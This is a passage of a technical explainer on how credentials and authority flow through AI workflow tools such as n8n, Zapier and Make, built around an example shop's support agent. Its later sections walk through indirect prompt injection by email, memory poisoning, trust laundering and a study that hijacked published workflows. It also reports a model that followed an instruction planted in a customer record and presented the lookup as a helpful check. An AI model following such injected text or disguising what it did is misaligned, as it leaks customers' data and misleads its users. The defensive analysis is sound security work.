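The first group, available on every plan, lets the client view and run scenarios that are switched on and set to run on demand. The client supplies the inputs, and the rest of the scenario runs as its builder made it. If the shop had a scenario that took an order number, checked the order and refunded the price paid, the model could choose the order but not the amount.

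The second group of scopes, for paid plans, covers account management. According to Make, it lets the client view and modify scenarios, connections, webhooks, data stores, teams and organizations. A client with both groups could change the refund scenario and then run it, so the check on the amount would no longer be a firm limit on the model. An assistant that helps build scenarios needs the second group, but an agent that answers customers doesn't. *Unit 3 · Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from Make's own course, gives the example of letting an AI system run scenarios but not modify them.

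Even the run scopes are broad by default. When the user signs in through OAuth, the scopes cover every active on-demand scenario in one organization. Make's *Connect using OAuth* says that narrowing this further requires a Teams plan or higher, with user accounts assigned to particular teams. A client that connects with an API key can by default run all such scenarios in all of the user's organizations. Make's *Scenarios as tools access control* explains how to restrict a key to one organization, one team or named scenarios by adding a parameter to the connection address, but the parameter doesn't affect management tools.

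That restriction has a weakness, because the parameter limits the address but not the key. The model normally can't edit the address in its client's settings, so the limit should stop a confused model. It presumably wouldn't stop a person who obtained the address, because the address contains the key. Make also offers MCP toolboxes for clients that should see only certain scenarios, and it recommends the general server only to people who don't need fine control.

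Make also limits how long a client waits for a scenario to answer, to 25 seconds over OAuth or 40 seconds with a key in the address. The scenario itself can continue for up to 40 minutes. The client receives an identifier that it can use to fetch the result later if it has the scope for reading scenarios. Without that scope, the client can't check whether the refund it started went through.

### Agents built by hand

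In a hand-built agent, a developer writes the loop that n8n, Zapier or Make would otherwise supply. The program often reads its keys from a configuration file or from environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

Suppose the shop's developer writes the support agent as a single program with five secrets in its environment. Each tool is a separate function, but all five run in the same process, where any code can read any of the secrets. The mail function could use the refund secret, and so could a library that the developer installed to format dates.

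Whether the model can read the secrets depends on its tools. If it can only call the five functions, it never receives them, just like the model on n8n. If the developer also lets it run commands or open files, it may be able to read the secrets as text. It can then use them in requests that no function was written to make, or repeat them in a reply.

Ganesan (2026) observes in *Agent Authenticator* that coding agents inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, which may include a GitHub token, a key for logging in to servers and cloud account credentials. Anyone who holds one of these bearer secrets can use it from any machine for anything it permits. The developer may have set them up for their own work, long before installing an agent, and never decided to give the agent any of them.

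One advantage of hand-built agents is that a developer can write any check, while a platform offers only the field settings its designers thought of. The refund function could accept only an order number and read the price from the order API, so the model could not get the amount wrong. The function could also make the other checks that the shop's webhook lacks. If written carefully, this could be the narrowest version of the support workflow. But a developer in a hurry can also write one function that sends any request to any address, with no platform default to limit it.

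Many developers get their tools from ready-made MCP servers, which they run on their own computers. The client starts the server as a separate program and typically gives it a key through an environment variable. Glama's *Server Configuration*, a directory entry for a server that runs Make scenarios, lists a Make API key among the required settings and specifies only two scopes, for reading and running scenarios. But the developer creates the key and could give it every available scope.

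Running each server as a separate program doesn't necessarily separate the secrets, because programs that run under the same user account can often read the same files. In describing how it governs MCP internally, Microsoft lists "local servers with too much reach" as a risk, meaning servers with excessive access to environment variables, files or system processes. In the 2025 attack known as s1ngularity, malicious versions of Nx, a software-building tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan recounts that the malicious code also started AI tools already installed on the machines and had them search for secrets. This was possible because any local process could read the keys on disk.

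### How common static keys are

Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. A personal access token is a long-lived secret that a user creates to let a program act as them.

If all three percentages refer to the full sample, they come to about 4,580, 2,760 and 440 servers, which leaves roughly 1,380 that need credentials of a kind Ganesan's summary doesn't describe. But the last two percentages might refer only to the servers that need credentials. Ganesan gives the figures in one sentence and doesn't explain how the analysts selected or classified the servers, so the exact proportions are less reliable than the general pattern.

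The count also covers published code, so a server that nobody runs counts as much as one with thousands of users. It doesn't measure how much each secret permits, either. A static key that can only read an order's status is safer than an OAuth token with full access to a mailbox. But a static key usually works until someone replaces it, so a copy left in an old file stays dangerous.

Such copies are easy to find. Ganesan also cites a 2026 survey of public code on GitHub, which found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117, or about one in eleven, were valid. The rest may have expired, been revoked or never been real. The survey found 28.65 million leaked secrets of all kinds in 2025, so MCP files account for a very small share so far.

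Ganesan proposes holding the keys in secure hardware, behind a separate program that signs requests for the agent, but nobody has fully built this yet. Vaults and proxies already keep secrets out of the model's context, but Ganesan objects that the secrets remain bearer tokens, which anyone who obtains them can use. The same objection applies to the credential stores of n8n, Zapier and Make, although a company with a dedicated security team probably protects its store better than a developer protects a laptop.

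### The four arrangements compared

The table shows the usual case for each arrangement. Its second row is about OAuth credentials. An API key has its own limits, and whoever creates the key at the service can narrow them only if the service allows it.

| | n8n | Zapier | Make | Hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the secrets live | n8n's credential store | Zapier's app connections; an outside client holds only a token for Zapier | Make's connections; an outside client holds only a token or key for Make | Environment variables or configuration files |
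| Who sets the scope at the other service | Mostly the credential type | The integration's developer | Make's request when the user signs in | The agent's developer |
| What the model can choose | Which tool to call, and the values left open | The same; in agentic mode, also which actions become tools | The same; with management scopes, also what the scenarios do | Whatever the code accepts; with a tool for running commands, potentially any use of the keys |
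| What the builder can fix for each tool | One operation and any of its fields; on an MCP server, only which tools to include | One action, with each field set, limited to a list or left open; in agentic mode, the model can enable further actions | One module or scenario, and the inputs left open | Anything the developer writes a check for |

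## Whose account a workflow uses when several people share it

By default, a workflow acts under the accounts its builder connected, no matter who or what starts it. A colleague pressing a button, a customer filling in a public form, or a timer might start it. In each case, the mail provider or order system receives a valid token and treats the request as the account holder's own. *n8n Credential Sharing*, a post by NHI Mgmt Group, which covers the security of machine accounts, explains that such systems usually "trust the token, not the person who clicked run".

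n8n calls a credential that works this way a fixed credential. Sharing one is often the easiest choice. Russ, in *Use the same workflow with different credentials*, had ten workflows that kept Google contacts up to date and wanted to run them for four people, each with their own account. If n8n couldn't switch credentials between runs, Russ would have 40 workflows to maintain. n8n does let a credential take its secret from the workflow's data, but the secret then passes through the workflow as ordinary data, where other steps may be able to read it.

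### Two employees with unequal access

Suppose Maya manages the shop and built the support workflow, and Ben answers the phone part-time. Customers who call have the same problems as customers who write, so Maya adds a chat window where Ben can type a complaint and start the same AI step. Ben has his own logins for some of the shop's systems, with less access than Maya's. As in the count of sixteen pairs, assume the tools let the model do everything the credentials allow.

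| Service | What Ben can do with his own login | What the AI step can do when Ben starts it | Whose name the service records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Nothing | Read all mail, send to anyone, delete any message | The support mailbox |
| Team chat | Read and post in two channels | Read and post in every channel the bot has joined | The bot |
| Customer records | Look up one customer at a time | Read, change, export and delete every record | Maya |
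| Refund webhook | Nothing | Request refunds of any amount, on any order | Nobody, since all callers use the same secret |
| Production order API | See an order's status | Read every order, change addresses, cancel orders | Maya |

Starting the workflow gives a person the use of every operation in the step's reach that they aren't allowed to carry out alone, so the people the shop trusts least gain the most. Maya probably gains nothing. Ben gains most of the third column. A customer who writes to the support address has no login, so they gain the step's whole reach.

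This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with the AI step in place of the compiler. Even if Ben is honest, he might ask the step to "sort out the duplicate order", and the model might cancel an order that he has no permission to cancel. The order system can't check Ben's permissions, because it has received only Maya's key.

Lending authority isn't always a mistake. People often share a workflow so that others can do one job without having direct access to the accounts it uses. If the workflow takes an order number, checks the shop's policy and refunds the price paid, Ben can give refunds without access to the shop's bank account, and Maya has decided in advance what authority she is lending. If the workflow instead has an AI step with broad tools, she is lending the authority to take any action the model might choose in response to Ben's message, and she may never have considered most of those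 actions.

### What the logs record

Suppose the model cancels the wrong order and the customer complains. The order system's log shows that the order was cancelled with Maya's key. To trace the cancellation to Ben, someone has to match its time to a run in n8n, then open that run and read the message that started it. This is manageable if only one workflow uses the key. But if three workflows and one of Maya's scripts use it, several runs may fit the time, and the script may have left no record.

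n8n describes the same problem with personal access tokens for GitHub, where a workflow's actions appear in the audit log as though the engineer who owns the token had done them by hand. The log then contains a plausible but false account of what happened, which can be worse than a gap because nobody has a reason to question it. Maya would have to prove that she didn't cancel the order.

The platform's records don't always supply what the service's log lacks. n8n's *Understand instance roles* warns owners that they cannot see who created a workflow. (An instance is one installation of n8n, and its owner and administrators manage it.) The credential shown for a step in the editor can also be wrong. In *N8n credential picker no longer shows shared/personal credentials after update (admin user)*, eduardochaves reported that some nodes displayed "No credential" after an update but still ran successfully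 with credentials that colleagues had shared. People who replied attributed this to an interface bug. An administrator who relied on the display would have thought those nodes had no access to anything.

Since June 2026, a builder can at least record who started a run from a form. A setting called n8n User Auth restricts the form to people signed in to n8n, and n8n gives the workflow the submitter's ID, name and email from their account rather than from what they typed. An ordinary step could then write "requested by Ben" on the order. If the model were responsible for the note, it might leave it out or name the wrong person. The order system would still record Maya as the account that acted, whichever step handled the note.

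n8n has a fuller version for companies that embed it in their own products. Under a standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a system can act on a user's behalf, and n8n says that its audit trail keeps both identities, so it shows who requested an action and who performed it. This is an Enterprise feature. Both names would have to reach the order system too before its log could show the same thing.

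### What happens when someone leaves

If Ben leaves, the shop will presumably close his logins for the customer records and the order system. The workflow never used those logins, so closing them doesn't limit what he could do through it. The shop must also remove his n8n account and change any secret he knew that could start the workflow from outside.

If the shop closes Maya's accounts when she leaves, her tokens stop working and the workflow breaks. If it leaves them open to keep customers happy, the workflow keeps running under the name of someone who no longer works there.

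An administrator who deletes an active user must either copy that person's workflows and credentials to another user or delete them permanently, according to n8n's *Add and remove users*. Copying changes the owner inside n8n, but a token still belongs to the same account at the mail provider. Maya may also have kept the API keys she pasted into n8n. Deleting her n8n account doesn't disable her copies, so the shop has to replace each key at the service that issued it. Replacing five credentials might take an afternoon, provided somebody has a list of everything else that uses them.

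A company can avoid much of this by giving the workflow its own identity. In June 2026 n8n added support for GitHub Apps, which an organization registers once and installs on the repositories and with the permissions it chooses. n8n points out that such an app keeps working when someone leaves, that the log attributes activity to the app rather than to a colleague, and that the app's permissions can be narrower than a classic token's.

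With Microsoft's equivalent, a separate identity can still have broad access. n8n's Microsoft nodes can now sign in as an application instead of a person, with permissions across the company's whole Microsoft environment. n8n's examples include reading a shared mailbox and processing files in any user's drive. A workflow that used to break when one employee left could now keep running with access to everyone's files. An administrator who makes the change for that reason needs to check again afterwards what the workflow can access.

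Even a well-chosen application identity wouldn't show the shop whether Ben or a customer started a run. It would show that Maya hadn't cancelled the order, but someone would still need to check n8n's records to find out who had requested the cancellation.

### n8n's older sharing rules

For a long time, sharing a workflow in n8n also meant letting others use its credentials. n8n's *Share with others* still states this rule. When a creator shares a workflow with people, they become editors and can use every credential in it, including those nobody has shared with them separately. They can run the workflow and change most of it, but they can't edit a node that uses a credential that hasn't been shared with them.

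This lock protects an ordinary workflow fairly well. Ben could run a step that emails customers but couldn't open it and change the recipient. An AI step weakens the protection because the credentials belong to the tools, while the instructions are in the AI Agent node. By n8n's stated rule, an editor who can't change the mail tool could still rewrite the instructions that determine how the model uses it. The editor could then influence any field the builder left for the model to fill in.

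Instance administrators had even more power. konradsl, who administered an n8n Cloud instance with several users, reported in *Security risk using credentials from other users in the same n8n instance* that the credential overview showed only konradsl's own credentials and those that others had shared. But when konradsl added an Outlook node, the list also included every other user's private credentials. With these, konradsl could have read, changed or deleted those users' email and calendar events. A colleague's credential had already been used once by accident, because the editor had preselected it and its default name, "Microsoft Outlook OAuth2 API", didn't show whose it was.

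Someone explained in a reply that anyone with access to a workflow can use its credentials. konradsl asked whether administrators, who have access to all workflows, therefore had access to all credentials by design, and the answer was yes. People in another thread, *Owners and Admins can get access to sensitive user data*, objected more strongly. One had expected a login made through OAuth to stay personal unless its owner shared it. Another, an administrator, didn't want to be able to impersonate almost everyone in the organization.

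Linx Security tested the same behaviour in n8n Cloud. NHI Mgmt Group, which summarized the results, reported that project members and instance administrators could use credentials that someone else had created and never explicitly shared. The group advises companies to treat even personal projects as shared, because storing a credential in one did not guarantee that only its creator could use it.

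The old design is reasonable in some ways. A business doesn't want its invoicing to stop because the only person allowed to run it is on holiday, and an administrator who can repair any workflow is useful. Hardly anyone would mind this arrangement for a database password that belongs to the company. The objections in the forum were mainly about Gmail, Google Drive and Outlook, where the account belongs to a particular person and mail sent from it appears to come from them.

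The rules also worked only if n8n enforced them everywhere. NVD's *CVE-2026-54307 Detail* describes a flaw that let an editor of a shared workflow use other people's credentials through parts of n8n's programming interface that only partially enforced credential ownership. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.55, 2.25.7 and 2.26.2.

### The change in version 2.46

n8n version 2.46.0, released on October 27, 2026, runs each workflow as a particular person, and the run can use only the credentials that this person may use. Members of a team project can now select their own personal credentials in its workflows without sharing them. Their teammates can see that a workflow uses such a credential but can't run or publish the workflow with it.

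If Ben opens a workflow that uses Maya's personal credential, n8n disables the run and publish buttons and names the credential and its owner. He can still edit the workflow and switch to his own credential. n8n also hides the data from runs that used Maya's credential, including data returned by any workflow called during those runs. Workflows that were already live keep running.

To let Ben press the button again, Maya has to share the credential with him, which gives him more access than he had under the old rule. Under that rule, he could run her workflow but couldn't edit the nodes that held her credentials. According to n8n's *Share credentials securely*, the recipient of a shared credential can't view or edit the secret but can use the credential in their own workflows. Ben could therefore attach it to a new HTTP Request tool and use everything its scope allows. It would be safer for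 Maya to keep the credentials to herself and let Ben start a narrow published workflow, if the trigger permits it.

The new rule also does little about credentials that belong to a project rather than a person. According to n8n's *See available roles*, project roles apply to the project's credentials, and project editors can create, update and delete those credentials as well as run workflows. If Maya had stored all five credentials in a team project where Ben is an editor, Ben could still use them all.

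### Which rule applies where

Under n8n's new rule for team projects, only a personal credential's owner and people the owner has shared it with directly can run or publish workflows that use it, according to *Organize work in projects*. Sharing the credential with the project extends this ability to every member. Instance owners and administrators also need the credential shared with them.

The rule for personal spaces is less clear. Every n8n user has a personal space, and on the Community edition it is their only project. The older rule appears in n8n's instructions for sharing individual workflows. Users can add individual people only to workflows in a personal space, so if the older rule still applies, it applies there. But the announcement of version 2.46 makes no exception for personal spaces. Both statements could be true if sharing a workflow counts as permission to use its credentials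 inside that workflow. A builder who shares a workflow from a personal space should assume that the recipient can act with every credential in the workflow.

n8n says that owners and administrators can still view and share all credentials on an instance, so an administrator could apparently share Maya's mailbox credential with themselves and start using it. They would have to do this deliberately, and the credential's Sharing tab would list them as a user, so the change should prevent accidents like konradsl's but not stop a determined administrator. n8n adds that an administrator's role "only extends to their own personal space", which might mean that workflows there can still use colleagues' credentials.

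### Shared connections on Zapier and Make

Zapier is stricter by default, since only the owner of a new app connection can use it in Zaps. On Team and Enterprise plans the owner can share the connection, and Zapier says colleagues can then create Zaps with the account without its login. Once Maya has shared the order system's connection, Ben can build new workflows with it, as he can with a shared n8n credential. Zapier suggests connection names such as "Gmail - Marketing", which would at least have helped konradsl notice the wrong mailbox.

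Zapier separates overseeing an MCP server from using it. According to Zapier's *Server access*, a colleague with access to Maya's server can review its settings and history or help manage its tools, depending on their role, but can't connect their own AI client to it. Account owners and super admins have access to all servers by default. If Ben needs the same tools, Maya can share what Zapier calls a tool bundle, and he gets an independent server. This matches each person to their own account better than giving him her connection token would. But a colleague who manages tools on Maya's server can still change what her AI client can do.

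On Make, a user with permission to run scenarios can gain authority in the same way. If Ben's AI assistant has that permission, it could start a scenario that acts through a connection Maya chose. How much authority Ben gains depends mostly on which inputs Maya left open.

### End-user credentials

Another solution is an end-user credential, which makes the workflow use the account of whoever runs it. In n8n's *End-user credentials*, a project administrator sets up a template once, with the details the other service needs to recognize n8n. Each person then signs in with their own account. n8n uses Ben's connection when Ben runs the workflow and Maya's when she does. If Ben hasn't connected an account yet, he has to do so first.

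In the earlier formula for reach, S stood for the operations that a credential's scope permits. With an end-user credential, S depends on the person u who starts the run:

R(u) = (T₁ ∩ S₁(u)) ∪ (T₂ ∩ S₂(u)) ∪ … ∪ (Tₙ ∩ Sₙ(u))

A token that Ben grants can't normally do more than Ben can, so when he starts the workflow, R(u) stays within what he could already do. The 2.46 rule, by contrast, decides only whether Ben may use Maya's credential, and if he may, he gets the same reach as Maya. End-user credentials also improve the record, because the order system would log Ben's actions under his own name.

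They also protect privacy. Anyone with access to the workflow's runs can see when a run happened and whether it succeeded, but only the person who started it can see the data in the nodes that used their account. Everyone else, including instance administrators, sees redacted output. Administrators can see how many people have connected accounts, but nothing about any individual connection. The redaction makes workflows harder to fix, since Maya can't look at the data to see why Ben's run failed. Another drawback is that deleting a template in n8n removes every user's connection.

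Builders can mix the two types of credential in one workflow. n8n's example reads each user's Gmail inbox and sends a summary to Slack. If the Slack credential is a shared team account, everyone in the channel can read the summary, because the redaction covers only what n8n displays about the inbox. An AI step with the same two credentials could copy whole messages from a private inbox into a shared channel, so the Slack tool needs as much attention as the Gmail tool.

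The feature is in preview, and n8n advises against relying on it in production. It currently requires an Enterprise plan and a team project, supports only OAuth credentials, and allows one account per person for each template. It works when someone runs a workflow by hand, through n8n's own chat, or through an MCP, webhook, form or hosted chat trigger. For webhooks, forms and hosted chat, the person must sign in to n8n.

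These limits rule out most of the shop's workflow, because only the mailbox credential uses OAuth and the other four would stay fixed. The mailbox is also a poor fit, because if Ben connected his own account, customers would get replies from his address rather than the shop's. The feature suits an internal assistant much better, such as one that reads an employee's own calendar or looks up documents the employee is allowed to open.

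Choosing an account at run time also requires its own checks. NVD's *CVE-2026-54305 Detail* describes missing ownership checks in an n8n feature called Dynamic Credentials, whose name suggests a similar purpose. A logged-in attacker could replace another user's stored tokens with tokens for an account the attacker controlled. Workflows would then act under the attacker's identity, so data meant for the other user's account could go to the attacker's. n8n fixed this in the same releases as the other flaw.

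### Runs that no employee starts

Most of the shop's runs start with an email from a customer, who has no n8n account and no login for any of the five services. n8n doesn't include email or schedule triggers among those that work with end-user credentials, and it's hard to see how it could, since a scheduled run has no user whose credentials it could use.

michael4789, in *Gumloop form interface is now asking to link credentials*, met this problem on Gumloop, another automation platform. A form there had started asking the people who filled it in to connect accounts. A reply explained that this was expected, because Gumloop runs a workflow with the credentials of whoever submits it, not those of its builder. This makes sense for teammates who each have a Google account. But a customer with a broken kettle can't supply a login for the shop's order system, and the shop wouldn't want to issue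 one.

When a timer or a stranger's email starts a run, the workflow has to use somebody else's authority. n8n says that every run acts as a person, but its announcement of version 2.46 doesn't specify who that person is in these cases. The new version does stop people from publishing a workflow with a credential they can't use, which suggests that the person is most likely the publisher. If so, the support workflow still acts as Maya for every customer who writes in.

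Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, chooses the account according to what triggers the workflow. According to Elastic's *Workflow authorization*, a scheduled run has the privileges of whoever last saved the workflow. A senior colleague who corrects a typo could therefore give every later run more access, and a junior colleague who does the same could break the workflow. An event-based run has the privileges of the user whose action, such as adding a comment to a case, caused the event. This avoids the confused deputy problem, but it works only when that person already has an account in the system.

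Elastic also lets a builder assign a service account, which belongs to the workflow rather than to an employee. Every run then uses that account's privileges, no matter who starts the run or last saved the workflow, and Elastic obtains a short-lived credential for each run. Service accounts would end the shop's dependence on Maya, and the support workflow would appear in the order system's log instead of her name. But a customer's request for a refund on someone else's order would arrive under the same account as a legitimate request, so the code behind the refund webhook would still have to check whose order it is.

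## How text from outside can direct an AI step that holds credentials

A customer who emails the shop has no login for any of its systems, but the email becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next tool call. A stranger can therefore attempt indirect prompt injection by putting instructions in an email. If the model follows them, n8n carries them out with the shop's credentials.

### From an email to a tool call

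Suppose a stranger sends the support address what looks like an ordinary complaint about a late parcel. The stranger has written part of it for the model, hoping to get another customer's address and order history. If the attack works, the run goes like this:

1. The trigger picks up the email, and n8n sends its text to the model along with Maya's instructions and the descriptions of the tools.
2. The model returns a call to the customer-records tool, with the other customer's name as the value.
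3. n8n adds the shop's API key and sends the request. The records service finds the key valid and returns the record.
4. n8n passes the record to the model, which writes a reply containing it.
5. n8n sends the reply to the stranger with the mailbox token.

The stranger never obtains a credential, and the records service and the mail provider both work as designed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there.

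The attack depends on the model's choice in step 2. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, explains that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but that they follow them whoever wrote them. He adds that everything the model receives ends up in one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The model can't reliably weigh an instruction by its source.

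n8n's AI Agent node makes this slightly worse for a support mailbox, because the email arrives as the prompt, where a chat user's own message would go. The model may therefore treat the stranger as the person it is working for.

Other areas of computing have dealt with similar problems by separating instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and other institutions, gives two examples. An operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so that data from outside can't run as a program. A database can receive a command and its values separately, so that text typed into a form isn't treated as part of the command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to treat the text between them as data, but the paper describes most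 such measures as best-effort, and persistent attackers have repeatedly got past them.

Strict separation would also stop the support workflow from doing its job, because the step exists to act on emailed instructions such as "Please refund my kettle". A request to refund a neighbour's kettle may have the same wording and differ only in whether the customer is entitled to ask. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that hostile data can do harm even when the model ignores every instruction in it, because the data can still end up as a value in a tool call. For example, a customer might give someone else's order number in an otherwise ordinary refund request.

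### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Injected text can do little damage in a step that only labels messages as urgent or routine. An attacker can steal data when a step combines the three properties that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Besides email, data can leave through any tool that makes web requests, an image that loads from the attacker's server, or a link that someone clicks.

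The shop's credentials supply all three several times over.

| Service | Can outside text come in through it? | Does it hold private data? | Can the model send or change something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Yes, anyone can write to it | Yes, all past mail | Yes, it can send and delete mail |
| Team chat | Indirectly, when a note quotes a customer | Yes, colleagues' conversations | Yes, it can post messages |
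| Customer records | Indirectly, through names and notes that customers supply | Yes | Yes, it can change and delete records |
| Refund webhook | Probably not | Very little | Yes, it can pay out money |
| Production order API | Indirectly, through delivery instructions | Yes | Yes, it can change addresses and cancel orders |

The mailbox has all three properties by itself. Willison describes the same situation in GitHub's official MCP server. It could read public issues, which anyone could file, access private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data.

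Meta turned the idea into a rule for developers four months later. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

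A new session starts with an empty context. Meta says that if a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent shouldn't run unsupervised, and a person or some other reliable check should validate what it does.

The main difference from the trifecta is that Meta's Rule of Two also covers damage that involves no data theft. A fraudulent refund costs the shop money without revealing anything private, so it falls outside the trifecta. It falls under Meta's property C because it changes state, as does cancelling an order or deleting mail. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed this addition and called the Rule of Two the best practical advice available while reliable defences don't exist.

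Willison soon objected, though, to Meta's diagram marking the combination of A and C as safe, because an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, an AI step might read customers' emails and call the refund webhook without having access to customer data. Meta's rule allows this step only if the refund system doesn't count as a "sensitive system" under B. It surely should count, but then so should almost anything else worth protecting from change. The rule then amounts to a simpler and stricter one, that an unsupervised step that has read a stranger's text should not be able to change anything important.

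Meta's own example is an assistant called Email-Bot, which reads its owner's mail and sends replies. Removing any one property prevents a malicious email from extracting the contents of the inbox. For the shop, each of these removals is costly:

- Without A, the step would read mail only from trusted senders, but a support address exists to receive mail from strangers.
- Without B, it could answer questions about opening hours but not about where a parcel is.
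- Without C, it could draft replies and suggest refunds, and a person would have to send or approve them.

Letting the mail tool reply only to the sender would protect Email-Bot's owner well if the bot answered only trusted senders. It would not be enough for the shop, where the sender may be an attacker and the reply can still give them another customer's record.

Meta also says that an agent can safely switch configurations during a session if the order of its steps prevents the attack. For example, it could browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The support workflow can't use this order, because it has to read the email, look up the private data and then reply.

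The shop's step therefore needs all three properties, so Meta's rule requires supervision. Meta admits that the rule is hard to apply to background processes, where approvals can be disruptive or ineffective. Meta also presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, because following the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes by the model.

### Trust laundering

To apply the Rule of Two, a builder must decide which inputs are untrustworthy, and this gets harder as text moves through a workflow. *Weird Machine Compositors* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) uses the term "trust laundering" for what happens when each step treats its input as being as trustworthy as the step's own surroundings. Text from an outsider then gains authority at each stage, although nobody has decided to trust it.

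Their example has four steps. A public form receives a name, an email address and a question. A code step adds information to the request, a third step formats a response, and a fourth uses a stored credential to send it. The visitor's text is plainly untrusted when it arrives, but after the code step it looks like the workflow's own data, and the last step sends it to another service as part of an authorized request.

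Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security developed the idea to explain flaws in how n8n evaluated expressions, and they leave open whether their framework extends to workflows in which one step is a language model. A model plausibly makes laundering worse in one respect, because it may summarize or rephrase a stranger's words so that they read like something the shop wrote. A formatting step usually copies the words, so someone can search for them later.

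Suppose the AI step takes a claim from a stranger's email and posts it in the staff chat: "Customer has confirmed a new delivery address for order 5512." If Maya later builds a second workflow that reads the support channel and updates orders, she might reasonably class the chat as internal, because the note comes from the shop's own bot. Splitting the job into two sessions would make the second workflow appear to have only properties B and C, and so satisfy Meta's rule, but a stranger could still influence it by writing to the support address.

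Outside text can also direct an assistant through its memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which text from an untrusted document or website entered the Memories feature, where the app presumably treated it as the user's own preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. n8n's free-standing agents can recall material from earlier sessions, so they could plausibly carry hostile text from one session to the next, although the ChatGPT attack is not evidence that anyone has done this on n8n.

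Instructions can also reach an AI agent through customer records. Reco, a security company, put an instruction in a note in a customer record and gave an agent a task that involved reading it. The agent's model, Claude Fable 5, had been explicitly told to treat record fields as data and never follow instructions in them. It still looked up an unrelated company's deal, as the note directed, and presented the search as a helpful check for the user. This shows that telling a model to treat records as data doesn't guarantee that it will. However, it is a single example from a company that sells security, and it doesn't show how often the model would do the same.

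One remedy would be information-flow control, which labels each piece of text with its source and keeps the label as the text moves. This works in ordinary programs, where a tracking system can follow each value. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that it is harder with a language model because, when the model receives text from several sources, the only safe assumption at present is that its output carries all their labels. Every run of the support workflow begins with a stranger's email, so every reply, refund and chat note would count as untrusted. That label would be correct, but it wouldn't help Maya tell a good refund from a bad one.

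### How many published workflows an outsider can hijack

In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often outsiders can take control of an AI step in published workflows. They built a program called JAW and ran it on n8n's public templates and on workflows for GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs in response to events such as a comment on a software project.

Their threat model fits the shop closely. An honest person has set up the workflow and given its AI step legitimate access to keys, databases or other services. The attacker has no such access. On n8n, the attacker can do what any member of the public can, such as send an email, fill in a form or write to a chatbot, but isn't a user of the workspace and can't run, edit or approve workflows. The attack succeeds if the attacker's text makes the AI step leak a secret, read or change data that outsiders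 can't, or send requests the attacker chooses to a connected service. The threat model also includes workflows that only a staff member can start, since they may do so without noticing the hostile text.

JAW analyses each workflow in three ways:

1. **Path analysis** reads the workflow and the code it calls to find out whether an outsider's action can reach the AI step, and what conditions the action must meet.
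2. **Prompt analysis** runs the workflow with marked text, then records how the workflow alters the text and where it appears in the model's input. This shows, for instance, whether a warning labels it as untrusted.
3. **Capability analysis** collects the tools available to the model and tests which calls go through. A platform may describe a tool to the model but block some uses of it.

JAW then uses the results to write an attack and revise it over repeated attempts. It counts an attack as successful only if it finds concrete evidence, such as a leaked secret or a changed database. The path analysis took 52 seconds per workflow on average. Running a workflow for the other two analyses took about eight minutes and cost $0.62 in model fees. Of the workflows that reached the attack stage, 90% finished within an hour. An attacker could presumably afford a similar search.

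JAW hijacked 4,174 of 112,568 GitHub workflows (3.7%) and 8 of 9,154 n8n templates (0.09%). Fendley and colleagues name two of the n8n templates, Chat-with-DB and Cybersecurity-Bot. Chat-with-DB starts from a chat message and has a tool for a Postgres database, and JAW made it run database commands that an attacker could choose. Cybersecurity-Bot starts from a Telegram message and has a tool that runs commands on the server, which JAW was able to control. Both templates used an old model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and neither had a safeguard in its prompt or code. The researchers reported both cases but list no acknowledgment or fix for either.

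Both involve broad tools that leave a great deal to the model, so an outsider who directs the model gets nearly the same freedom.

### What the low n8n figure can mean

The n8n rate is about one-fortieth of the GitHub rate, but this doesn't show that n8n workflows are much safer, mainly because the researchers divided by every public template in n8n's gallery. That total includes templates with no AI step, which nobody could hijack in this way, and the researchers don't report how many templates had an AI step. If 1,000 templates had one that outsiders could reach, eight successes would be 0.8% of them. If only 200 did, the rate would be 4%. The GitHub figure may have the same problem, since Fendley and colleagues don't report how many of those workflows contain an AI step either.

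An n8n template also might run in thousands of companies or none, whereas the GitHub workflows came from repositories with at least one change in the past year, so many of them were probably in use. People who import a template often change the model, the instructions or the tools. They might remove a dangerous tool, or add a mailbox to a template that was harmless without one.

The tests on n8n used mock credentials or local stand-ins for the services, so it is somewhat uncertain how the results apply to real accounts. Because a mock credential may not enforce the scope that a real service would, some attacks that worked in the tests could fail against a token with narrow permissions. Other attacks might have failed because a stand-in returned too little realistic data, but would have worked with a full mailbox.

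JAW's method probably also missed some cases, because it counted a path as open to outsiders only when its analysis could confirm this. All eight n8n cases involve just two of the many official n8n nodes that can serve as tools. JAW is well suited to detecting a leaked key or an attacker's command running on a server. An unjustified refund is harder to detect, because a program without the shop's policy can't distinguish it from any other refund. JAW may therefore be least likely to find the kind of harm that matters most in a support workflow.

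The eight cases show that an outsider's message can take over an AI step in a workflow that n8n's gallery offers for reuse, but they don't give a useful estimate of how many live n8n workflows are vulnerable.

### A case that Google acknowledged and fixed

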